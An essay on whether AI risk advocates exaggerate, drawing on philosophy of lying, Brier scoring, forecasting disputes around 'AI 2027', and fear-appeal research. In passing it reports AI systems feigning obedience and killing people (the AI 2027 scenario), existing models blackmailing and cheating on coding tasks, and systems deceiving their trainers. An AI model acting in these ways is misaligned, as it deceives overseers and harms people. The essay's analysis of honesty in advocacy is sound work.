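# Should AI risk advocates ever overstate the danger? Fear appeal research and the ethics of exaggeration

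## What counts as overstating a danger?

An AI risk advocate is anyone who publicly warns that artificial intelligence (AI) could do severe harm, in order to change policy or behaviour. Advocates include campaigners, academic researchers and employees of AI companies. Two of the best known are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. Advocates worry about loss of control, in which an AI system pursues something its makers did not intend and nobody can stop it, and about misuse, such as using AI to help make a biological weapon. Many think the outcome could be human extinction. Their demands range from safety testing before release and legal liability for developers to limits on computing power, an international treaty, or a halt to the most advanced work.

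Opponents of AI risk advocates often say that they exaggerate, and some people who share the advocates' worry wonder whether exaggerating would help. Both groups need a clear idea of what exaggeration is, because a frightening message can be accurate and a speaker can be badly wrong in good faith.

### Fear appeals

Psychologists have studied frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly in public health. They call a message a fear appeal if it describes a danger to move people to a recommended action. Many fear appeals also include an efficacy statement, which tells people that the action works or that they can carry it out. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pools 248 samples from earlier experiments and distinguishes depicted fear, which is how frightening a message's content is, from the fear its audience feels. The distinction matters because the experiments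 measured fear directly in only 71 of the 248 samples.

To compare experiments that used different questionnaires, Tannenbaum and colleagues converted each result to an effect size called d. This is the average score of the people who saw the more frightening message minus the comparison group's average, divided by the standard deviation (the spread of individual scores). If a questionnaire about getting vaccinated has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the warned group averages 53 and the comparison group 50, d is 0.3. A positive d means that the warned group ended up closer to the recommendation, and a negative d means that the message backfired. They found an average d of 0.29, which is between what researchers usually call small (0.2) and medium (0.5). At that size, if scores follow a bell curve, about 61 in 100 of the people who saw the warning score above the comparison group's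 average, compared with 50 if the warning had no effect.

A message can be more frightening without being more exaggerated. In one set of messages in their review, the milder version told women that one in fourteen would develop breast cancer, and the stronger version gave the same figure but added that the reader ran that risk too. Another pair varied how severe the disease sounded by changing what it was compared with. The stronger message compared it with cancer of the uterus, from which 90% to 95% of patients recover, and the milder one compared it with lung cancer, from which 90% die. So an experiment that finds the more frightening message more persuasive may not have tested exaggeration.

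### One belief, five cases

Suppose an advocate believes there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, meaning that humans permanently lose control over the future before 2100. The example specifies an outcome and a date because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out, an extinction probability is informative only when its time horizon, assumptions, evidence and endpoint are clear.

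**Honest miscalibration.** An advocate who says 10% when the evidence supports only 3% is wrong by a factor of more than three, but if she believes her figure, she has not lied. On the traditional definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to believe. The entry illustrates this with Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks he has made this up, but the comrade is there, so his lie happens to be true. Marsili's *Lying and Insincerity* states the principle this way: "Sincerity is measured against the mind, not against the world." A critic who shows that the evidence supports only 3% has therefore shown that the advocate made an error. To show that she exaggerated,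 the critic would also need evidence of what she believes, which makes disputes over real advocates difficult.

**Strategic exaggeration.** Now she says 50%, hoping that a bigger number will get a law passed. She believes the number is false and wants people to believe it, so it is a lie by the traditional definition. Definitions of lying differ in their details, but Carson holds in *Lying, deception, and related concepts* that every reasonable one requires an insincere statement, and hers is one.

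Strategic exaggeration includes more than lying. In *Lying and Certainty*, Marsili treats insincerity as a gap between the confidence a speaker has and the confidence the speaker expresses. In Marsili's example, a politician who thinks that Iraq probably has weapons of mass destruction says flatly that it has them. Marsili calls this inaccurate and perhaps misleading, but not a lie, because the politician thinks the statement more likely true than false. Likewise, an advocate who puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% and drops the "probably" for effect, announcing "AI will destroy us", exaggerates without lying. Marsili also regards a sentence that begins with "perhaps" as a supposition, too weak to count as an assertion. On this view, someone who is sure that humanity will survive the decade can say "perhaps we will all be dead by 2030" and mislead people without lying.

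The case is harder when the listener distrusts campaigners. Suppose he puts the risk at 2% and the advocate puts it at 10%. She expects him to discount whatever she says, so she says 50% in the hope of moving him to 10%. Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, argues that the wrong of lying is "expected epistemic damage", meaning that the liar expects a trusting listener to end up further from the truth as the liar sees it. If this listener had taken 50% at face value, he would have gone from 8 points below the advocate's estimate to 40 points above it. With the discount he lands exactly on it, so the statement doesn't count as a lie under Krauss's test. It doesn't count as one under the traditional definition either, since she never wanted him to believe the 50%. Marsili, in *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, rejects Krauss's test and looks to the assertion itself. On his view, she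 has lied if she thinks the statement more likely false than true, whatever she expects it to do to his estimate. On any of these accounts, the statement is strategic exaggeration, because she claims a higher risk than she believes in order to produce an effect.

An advocate who puts the risk at 10% is using **selective emphasis** if she says "some experts put it at 50%" and stops. Some experts do, so the sentence is true, but it can still mislead. Philosophers call this a palter. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies, truthfully, that he has been ill for two weeks, but doesn't mention their date the night before. Most definitions of lying require the speaker to state a falsehood outright, so they class her reply as misleading rather than lying. Some linguists do count a deliberately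 false implication as a lie, and Marsili cites surveys in which ordinary people do not draw the line where philosophers expected. If the advocate hopes listeners will conclude that the risk is about 50%, she is trying to give them a belief she does not hold. She could quote the same experts honestly by adding that others give far lower figures and that her own is 10%.

An advocate is **bullshitting**, in the sense the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defines in *On Bullshit*, if she has stopped caring whether 10%, 20% or 50% is right and offers whichever figure suits her audience. Frankfurt contrasts the bullshitter with the liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to lead people away from it. The bullshitter ignores the truth, so she may be right by accident and might even say 10%, but she conceals that she wasn't trying to be accurate. Frankfurt thinks bullshit is unavoidable whenever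 circumstances require people to talk about things they don't understand. A television presenter who demands a percentage for the end of the world creates such circumstances, though "I don't have a number I trust" would be an honest reply. Whether bullshit is also lying depends on the definition. Marsili says it is not, while Carson's definition is loose enough to include it, since he counts as insincere any statement that the speaker "doesn't believe to be true".

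Finally, she says "10% is far too high to accept", which is strong but not overstated. She believes the number, and she believes people shouldn't tolerate a risk that high. Listeners may be alarmed or disagree, but the statement doesn't go beyond her view. Marsili lists hyperbole and metaphor among the things people can say without believing them literally and without lying, because speaker and audience both know the convention. An advocate can therefore normally say that AI companies are playing Russian roulette. But if she knows her audience will take this as an estimate, she is telling them the risk is one in six, which is higher than 10%.

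### Calibration and the Brier score

In some fields, people can check whether a forecaster's numbers run too high, usually by measuring calibration. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) defines a forecaster as calibrated if, for example, the answer turns out to be yes for roughly 10% of the questions on which the forecaster said roughly 10%. A forecaster can meet this standard without knowing much. If 100 cardinals are choosing one of their number as pope, a forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but has no idea who will win.

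Weather forecasting provides a fuller test. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, worried that scoring systems tempted forecasters into "hedging", meaning forecasting something other than what they thought would happen. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a score designed to remove that temptation. In its modern form, the score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

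Suppose 100 separate events each have a 10% chance, and ten of them happen. A forecaster who said 10% every time is off by 0.9 on those ten (0.81 when squared) and by 0.1 on the other ninety (0.01 when squared). The squared errors add up to 8.1 plus 0.9, for an average of 0.09. A forecaster who said 50% every time is always off by 0.5, for an average of 0.25. (Brier's original version also counted the error for the event not happening, so his figures would be 0.18 and 0.50.) *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) gives the general formula. If the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is p² − 2pq + q. This is lowest when p equals q, and any other forecast adds (p − q)². Saying 50% instead of 10% adds 0.4 squared, or 0.16, which is the difference between the two averages above. Forecasters therefore get the best expected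 score by saying what they believe.

This kind of scoring can't show whether someone exaggerated the chance of a single catastrophe. If the catastrophe never happens, an advocate who said 10% scores 0.01 and one who said 50% scores 0.25, where lower is better. If it does happen, they score 0.81 and 0.25, so the exaggerator looks like the better forecaster even though she also privately believed 10%. If it causes extinction, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. Repetition would not help much with small probabilities either. If the true chance is 3%, an honest estimate of 10% scores on average only 0.0049 worse than the right answer, so it would take a long run of similar risks to expose the error.

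*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a tournament on existential risk in which participants made their own forecasts and predicted one another's. Among the subject experts, the fifth who best predicted others' forecasts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1.1%, while the fifth who did worst put it at 32%. Among superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-range questions, the figures were 0.4% and 7%. This is some reason to take the lower numbers seriously, since people who understand opposing views may have weighed more arguments. But this skill is knowledge of other people's opinions, and a well-informed group can agree on the wrong number.

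Critics can still challenge the assumptions behind the advocate's 10% estimate, and they may persuade her that it is too high. But to show that she is exaggerating, they have to compare what she says with what she believes, because they can't prove it by pointing to a result.

### What an advocate can inflate

Advocates can overstate a danger most obviously by inflating its probability, but also by misrepresenting how bad the event would be, how soon it might come, how solid the estimate is or who agrees with it.

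| Dimension | What the advocate believes | What she says |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | "It's a coin toss." |
| Severity | People would permanently lose control of their future, but most would live | "There is a 10% chance that everyone dies." |
| Nearness | Most of the danger lies after 2040 | "There is a 10% chance within three years." |
| Certainty | 10% is a rough guess, and 2% or 30% would not surprise her | "Research has established that the chance is 10%." |
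| Expert agreement | Experts differ widely | "Experts agree that the chance is at least 10%." |

Four of the five statements give the advocate's real figure of 10% exactly or almost exactly, so a fact-checker who checked only that figure would pass them.

Advocates can easily overstate severity by accident, because people use "catastrophe", "existential risk" and "extinction" loosely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* distinguishes the last two. Extinction kills everyone, while a permanent loss of agency leaves people alive but unable to shape their future. The paper also gives the standard formula for expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the average loss if it happens. An advocate who doubles both the probability and the harm therefore makes the danger look four times as large.

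An advocate who believes the chance of catastrophe is 10% but says 2%, to seem reasonable at a government hearing, misreports her belief just as surely as one who says 50%. Marsili observes that people judge understatement more leniently, since a speaker who claims less confidence than she has seems merely prudent. That leniency applies to hedged statements, but reassurances about AI are often unhedged. Someone who believes there is a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe and says "AI will certainly not cause a catastrophe" claims more confidence than he has, as an alarmist does. The Brier formula gives equal penalties for overstating and understating a probability by the same amount. If the true chance is 10%, saying either 0% or 20% adds 0.01 to the expected penalty.

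## Are AI risk advocates exaggerating, or do they believe what they say?

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge quantities of text, first at OpenAI and then, from July 2026, at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure they are under, but did not call it fake. Coxon also said that researchers there see the hazards and carry on because they think a competitor would move faster if they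 stopped, and that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reports that he considers the risk from current models low but worries about what will happen once AI systems improve themselves. According to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026), Coxon went further a few days later, telling the BBC that failing to slow down soon carried "a strong chance" of ending humanity in the near term.

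Critics of AI risk warnings say the claims are false, untestable, or useful to AI companies. Few accuse advocates of claiming more danger than they believe exists.

### Wrong, untestable or self-serving

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) thinks the extinction claims are absurd, but he doesn't think Coxon is pretending. He regards Coxon's posts as useful testimony about what people at the two companies think, and Hubinger's reply as corroboration. He objects that these people know little about how the world works outside their technical field. Even if a machine were superintelligent and wanted to take over, somebody would still have to explain how it would manage to kill everyone, and Marcus has never seen an advocate do this with any sophistication.

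That objection concerns the severity of the forecast and doesn't address the possibility that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. In his headline, Marcus also denies a stronger claim than Hubinger made. If Hubinger's figure is not much above 10%, he too thinks humanity will probably survive the decade.

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, criticizes a more detailed scenario, "AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI pretends to be obedient, waits until humans are in its way and kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that one co-author, the blogger Scott Alexander, has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker finds the estimate incredible but treats it as Alexander's real opinion.

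The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists took Coxon and Hubinger at their word because the two build the technology. When Hinton said on the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose creations no one else can understand, and that they "now seem to believe this myth themselves".

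Even if Marcus, Pinker and Ball are right about the risk, they have shown only honest miscalibration.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that current training methods will give future AI systems preferences very unlike human ones, and that sufficiently powerful systems will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. In a response to the book, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that this theory makes no predictions that could turn out wrong. They have a stake in the argument, since they founded Mechanize, an AI company, and their critics tell them that their work will destroy the world.

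Millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares call this weak evidence of safety, because companies train chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. He could be planning that, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. They ask for a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems, so that somebody can check it in time, without needing a murderous superintelligence as proof.

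Yudkowsky and Soares do list some misbehaviour by existing models, including blackmail and cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are human vices, so they count against the idea that AI systems have alien drives. But this answer is open to a version of their own complaint, because if kindness and blackmail both show that an AI system is human-like, it is hard to say what would show that it isn't. One reader of the essay objected that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are capable enough to deceive their trainers, so only a purely logical argument is possible beforehand. Another thought the word "alien" was a distraction, because a superintelligent human would be dangerous too.

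Barnett and colleagues are right that the book gives readers little they could check in advance. But a person can sincerely believe an untestable theory. The complaint also doesn't apply to every advocate. "AI 2027" made dated predictions, and its authors have since graded them.

Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the accusation about motives in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an essay for AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision-making in Europe. In 1953, he writes, American cigarette executives decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He thinks AI executives do something new by drawing attention to enormous future dangers, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small. His evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk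 and other executives called for a pause on new language models, but none of them paused. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the industry's language about existential risk and praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

These events could have come from a cynical campaign or from the situation Coxon describes, in which people who believe in the danger keep building because they expect their rivals to. In both cases, executives would sign a letter asking for a pause and then not pause. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that anyone plotted in secret, and thinks it more likely that the executives noticed how well the story worked.

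Yudkowsky and Soares answer the same accusation in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on their book's website. They say that they and other researchers with no corporate incentive were warning about smarter-than-human AI years before these companies existed, and that they advised Sam Altman and Musk against founding OpenAI. They also argue that whether a danger is real doesn't depend on who profits or loses from discussing it. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from chief executives' self-interest that AI is safe. It does less to defend the executives, whom Yudkowsky and Soares accuse of playing the danger down. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but when he addressed Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, disinformation and several other concerns without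 including that one.

This doesn't prove concealment. Altman may have changed his mind in eight years, and Kayser-Bril mentions that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter about existential risk in May 2023. But if Altman shaped his testimony to suit Congress, he made the danger sound smaller.

### The opposite charge

Some advocates think the movement's real fault is understatement. In *Lying is cowardice, not strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabe (2023) argue that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the intention. In conversations about a pause, they had repeatedly heard people argue that stopping work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can) would be best but isn't feasible. These people reasoned that anyone who asked for a stop would lose influence over the measures that are feasible,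 so it was more sensible to be tactical and avoid outright lies.

Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, under which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. According to Leahy and Gabe, many people who publicly endorsed these policies privately believed that all progress towards AGI should stop, and that there was more than a 10% chance of everyone dying if it didn't. As a result, they wrote, people had often told them that their view was a minority one.

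The most popular comment on their post objected to the word "lying". The commenter wrote that most people would call this kind of silence misleading, and that supporting a second-best policy isn't necessarily dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it might pass. That seems right, provided she doesn't also deny wanting $20. But if she praises $15 so that everyone concludes she thinks it is enough, her selective emphasis misleads people just as it would if she used it to make a danger look bigger.

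Soares made a similar complaint in 2025. He thought many people whose real fear was extinction talked to politicians about something milder, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, because they expected it to be better received. In his experience, it often wasn't. Politicians were willing to hear the real worry and could tell when a speaker was embarrassed by it. He had advised supporters of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, to say openly that the bill was about extinction.

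Other members of the movement disagreed with Soares. One thought a stronger bill would have been easier to attack. Another put the risk nearer 25% than 90%. He said he couldn't honestly tell people that the whole enterprise was ridiculous and should stop, because he could imagine ways of stopping that would make things worse. So someone who sounds evasive to Soares may just be less certain than he is.

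In November 2025 the argument widened to deception in general. A participant in an online forum for AI safety researchers guessed that people are more likely to meet somebody trying to mislead them when dealing with the AI safety community than with a university department, a typical start-up or most political movements. Only AI companies and the US military seemed worse to him. He thought members of the AI safety community were unusually good at planning how to change other people's beliefs, and he cited FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had close ties to the community and collapsed in 2022.

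A colleague with ten years in the community answered that he had never seen this. He said his own organisation works hard on persuasion and tests its explanations on volunteers to find out what confuses them, but that its staff say what they believe, including what they are unsure of. He was happy to discuss confusing experimental results that weakened the case, though he admitted he wouldn't lead with them when time was short.

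His critic conceded that FTX and one other notorious group did not show what the community as a whole was like. The admission about leading with the strong results is more useful, because nearly every campaigner does this. A speaker with five minutes has to leave things out. That counts as selective emphasis if the listener ends up more confident than the speaker.

### How far sincere estimates differ

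Advocates who mean what they say still disagree widely about the size of the risk. Hubinger says it is more than 10% within a decade. Alexander gives a range of 20% to 33%, with no date. Soares has described colleagues arguing over whether the chance that AI kills everyone is above 90% or "only" about 25%. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, said in 2023 that as an optimist she would guess about 15%. The superforecasters in the tournament described earlier gave far lower figures for extinction from any cause.

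These estimates aren't directly comparable, because only some have a deadline and some assume that development continues unchecked. Even so, the evidence can't support both 25% and 90%, so some of these people must be badly miscalibrated.

### Four tests of sincerity

A critic can't tell from the number alone whether an advocate is sincere, so he has to look at her conduct: whether she says the same things in private as in public, corrects errors that overstate the danger as well as those that understate it, speaks out even when it hurts her own interests, and volunteers her uncertainties. "AI 2027" is a good test case because many people think the year in its title was alarmist and because its authors have published so much about their own forecasts.

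In *AI 2027*, AI systems take over the work of programmers early in 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of the year, and in the darker ending most people die in mid-2030. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his colleagues couldn't find good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through. A story like that needs dates, and they chose the year they considered most likely.

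The most likely year for an event, called the mode, can fall well before the median, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the other 48% spread thinly over later years. Her mode is 2027, but her median is 2029, when the running total passes 50%. She could honestly call 2027 the most likely year while thinking there was a 75% chance that it would pass without superhuman AI.

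"AI 2027" is a milder case of this. While the team was finishing the scenario, new modelling and evidence moved the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, to 2028. The team considered pushing the whole story back a year, but decided this would take too long and wouldn't change the implications.

**Do private and public statements match?** *AI 2027* discloses the gap between its timeline and its authors' median forecasts in the first footnote on its website, and Kokotajlo also mentioned it in an interview with a *New York Times* columnist. Pinker quotes their public wording, that 2027 was the "modal (most likely) year" and that their medians were "somewhat longer". Because they disclosed the gap, it is weak evidence of deceit. One sympathetic reader thought they were too gentle in conversation, where they talked about AI that might "end up taking over" although they had written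 a scene in which it kills nearly everyone. Coxon reports a bigger mismatch of this kind inside the companies. In a post that Marcus reproduces, Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear when he talks to them. If he is right, they publicly understate what they believe, though outsiders have only his account of those conversations.

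The AI Futures Project has published reassuring news as well as bad news. An advocate who wanted only to frighten people would keep quiet about the reassuring news. The project's timelines lengthened during 2025, and newspapers reported the change. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists several of these reports as mistaken, including a *Guardian* article headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) compared the scenario with events and found that progress on the predicted measures was running at about 65% of the forecast pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this figure to about 75%.

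Later revisions moved the dates earlier instead. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give it up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development down. At that point, a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines of the group, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

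They changed their minds about a year that had seemed too early in February. It seemed reasonable again in November because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and had guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI is speeding up research five months earlier than it does in the scenario.

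The forecasters have also conceded points to critics. After an outsider criticised their forecasting code in detail, they apologised for sharing a graph that did not show what their model typically predicted, and they dropped one of their arguments for expecting progress to accelerate. They do well on this test because that correction made their case less alarming.

**Does the speaker sacrifice or risk anything?** Coxon gave up his job and said he was leaving the industry. Marcus reports that opponents then spread falsehoods about his career and called him a political operative. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk more freely about the dangers. Hubinger kept his job but said publicly that his employer had no plan for the problem he works on, which few employees would do lightly. "AI 2027", by contrast, brought its authors a lot of attention. Almost a million people visited the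 website within a few weeks, and the authors received more podcast invitations than they could count. They did risk embarrassment by making predictions that anyone could check. But people who didn't believe the forecast could also have wanted that much attention, so we can learn little about the scenario from this test.

AI risk advocates mostly volunteer their uncertainties. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say that their earlier method has "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows how long a task an AI system must be able to finish to replace programmers. The November update begins with a warning that the modelling may contain mistakes, and includes METR's view that the true rate of progress could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

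The title "AI 2027" is the exception, because everyone who hears it learns the year and far fewer people read the footnote. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* concedes that its authors "didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". Even careful readers can get the wrong idea. Pinker says that Alexander gives no date for extinction, then suggests 2027 and notes that it is about six weeks away, although the passage he quotes at the top of his essay puts the killing in mid-2030.

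On this evidence, the title was not strategic exaggeration, because the authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for superhuman AI and said publicly that their median estimates were later. But the title led many people to think the authors expected superhuman AI by the end of 2027, which was a stronger claim than they believed in April 2025. They could have prevented this by putting the median on the front page.

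### Sincere and mistaken

Coxon could be sincere and also wrong, as Marcus thinks he is. Coxon insists that the fear inside AI companies "is not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replies that a warning can be both an alarm and an advertisement. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering selling shares to the public, and investors may reason that a technology capable of ending civilisation can also handle routine work such as email. Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not". If he is right, an advocate who passes all four tests can still make the companies richer.

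Self-deception is harder to detect. In the forum dispute of November 2025, one participant suggested that deliberate deceivers are less common than people who notice that a claim is useful and gradually stop questioning it. An advocate might start with an estimate of 10%, find that audiences respond better to 50%, and come to believe the higher number after a year of repeating it. She would give the same number to friends and journalists, readily admit that it could be 40% or 60%, and perhaps revise it now and then. She may also have given up a good salary for the cause. She would pass all four tests because she is no longer lying, but her audience would still be hearing a number that she first chose for its effect.

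## Does making a warning more frightening change what people do?

An advocate who raises her estimate from 10% to 50% to get a better response from audiences assumes that a more frightening message gets more people to act. Doubts about this go back to 1953, when Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school students illustrated lectures on dental hygiene. Some lectures dwelt on pain and infected gums while others barely mentioned them, and the mildest version changed the students' reported habits most. *Appeal to fear in health care* reports that Janis and Feshbach thought anxiety could make people stop paying attention, become hostile to the speaker, or protect themselves by forgetting the message and minimizing the danger.

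Janis later proposed that people become easier to persuade as fear rises from low to moderate, and harder to persuade as it rises further. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* describes this pattern as an inverted U. Fear is unpleasant, so people adopt advice that promises relief from it. But if a message frightens them too much, or the advice seems too weak to help, they may get relief by ignoring the danger instead. If Janis was right, an advocate who exaggerates could lose support even if nobody notices the exaggeration.

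### The extended parallel process model

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, in which the effect of fear depends on whether people think they can do anything about the danger.

People who hear a warning first judge how bad the outcome would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If the threat seems minor or unlikely, they give the advice no further thought.

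When a threat worries people, they then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action works and whether they can carry it out. If they are confident about both, they try to control the danger by following the advice. Otherwise, they try to control their fear, which may mean avoiding the subject, telling themselves that the warning is overblown, or getting angry with the person who gave it.

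Suppose an advocate on the radio puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and asks listeners to write to their representative in support of compulsory safety tests. If a listener thinks of AI as just a tool for writing emails, he does nothing. If she alarms him, he starts to wonder whether tests would catch a dangerous system and whether anyone would read his letter. He writes it if he thinks they would, but otherwise he decides she is a crank and changes the station.

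If she had said 50%, he would have been more frightened but no more confident that his letter would help. On Witte's model, that could lead him to change the station instead of writing. Some exaggerations would also make him less confident. If she told him that superintelligence was three years away when she expected it in fifteen, he might conclude that no law could pass in time.

Researchers disagree about whether a frightening message without an efficacy statement backfires (the strong version of the hypothesis) or merely persuades people less (the weak version). Tannenbaum and colleagues tested both, along with Janis's curve.

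### The average effect

Their meta-analysis statistically combines results from 127 earlier articles, covering 27,372 people in 248 separate samples. They kept only experiments that varied how frightening a message was and then measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. If an experiment had several groups, they compared the group that got the most frightening message with the group that got no message or, if there was no such group, the least frightening one.

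The average d of 0.29 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.35, which is roughly the range of averages compatible with the data. A check for unfavourable results missing from the literature found no sign of any.

The more frightening messages increased people's fear much more than they persuaded them. In the 71 samples with a direct measure of fear, these messages raised it by a d of 1.00, so about 84 in 100 of the people who saw them were more afraid than the comparison group's average. People in the same samples moved towards the recommendation by a d of only 0.30.

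Research on driving shows a similar pattern. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) pooled 13 experiments and found that threatening messages had a large effect on fear. But in the 27 driving safety samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, the average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was d = 0.11, with an interval (−0.10 to 0.33) that includes zero.

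Dolores Albarracín, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, says in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that a fear appeal "more than doubles the probability of change", but also that the effect is small and that fear appeals are no panacea. The published average, a d of 0.29, fits her second description better. The meta-analysis converted odds ratios to d by dividing their logarithm by 1.81. By the same formula, a d of 0.29 multiplies the odds that someone acts by about 1.7. If 20% of people would have acted anyway, the warning raises that to about 30%. Even the top of the confidence interval, 0.35, gives a multiple below 2.

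### Which warnings work better

Chance accounts for only about 15% of the variation among the 248 results. Most of the rest must come from differences between the experiments, such as what the messages said, what they recommended and who received them. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared the results by these and other differences.

| Message, action or audience | Average d | 95% interval | Samples |
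|---|---|---|---|
| Message with an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Message without one | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| One-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| Message stressing severity and personal risk | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |
| Message stressing severity only | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |
| University students | 0.34 | 0.24 to 0.43 | 145 |
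| General population | 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.29 | 45 |

Messages with an efficacy statement had twice the effect of those without one. But the messages without one still helped on average, which supports the weak version of the hypothesis and counts against the strong one. Warnings also worked better when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, rather than a habit, such as regular exercise. In AI advocacy, this is the difference between signing a petition and campaigning for years.

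Messages that stressed only how bad the outcome would be improved attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Messages that also stressed the audience's own risk did change behaviour. The intervals overlap, so the difference is only suggestive. Still, an advocate might do better to explain how a catastrophe would affect her listeners, which she can do without exaggerating, than to make it sound worse.

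Mentioning death didn't clearly help either. When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, messages that used the word had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for messages that avoided it. The intervals around those averages overlap slightly too.

These comparisons are all between different experiments, and those with efficacy statements may have differed from the others in further ways. Experiments that varied efficacy information internally avoid this problem, but their results conflict. In an anti-smoking study by Wong and Cappella (2009), a more threatening message had no effect on intentions to quit without efficacy information (−0.01) and a large effect with it (0.81). Each figure is based on almost 280 people.

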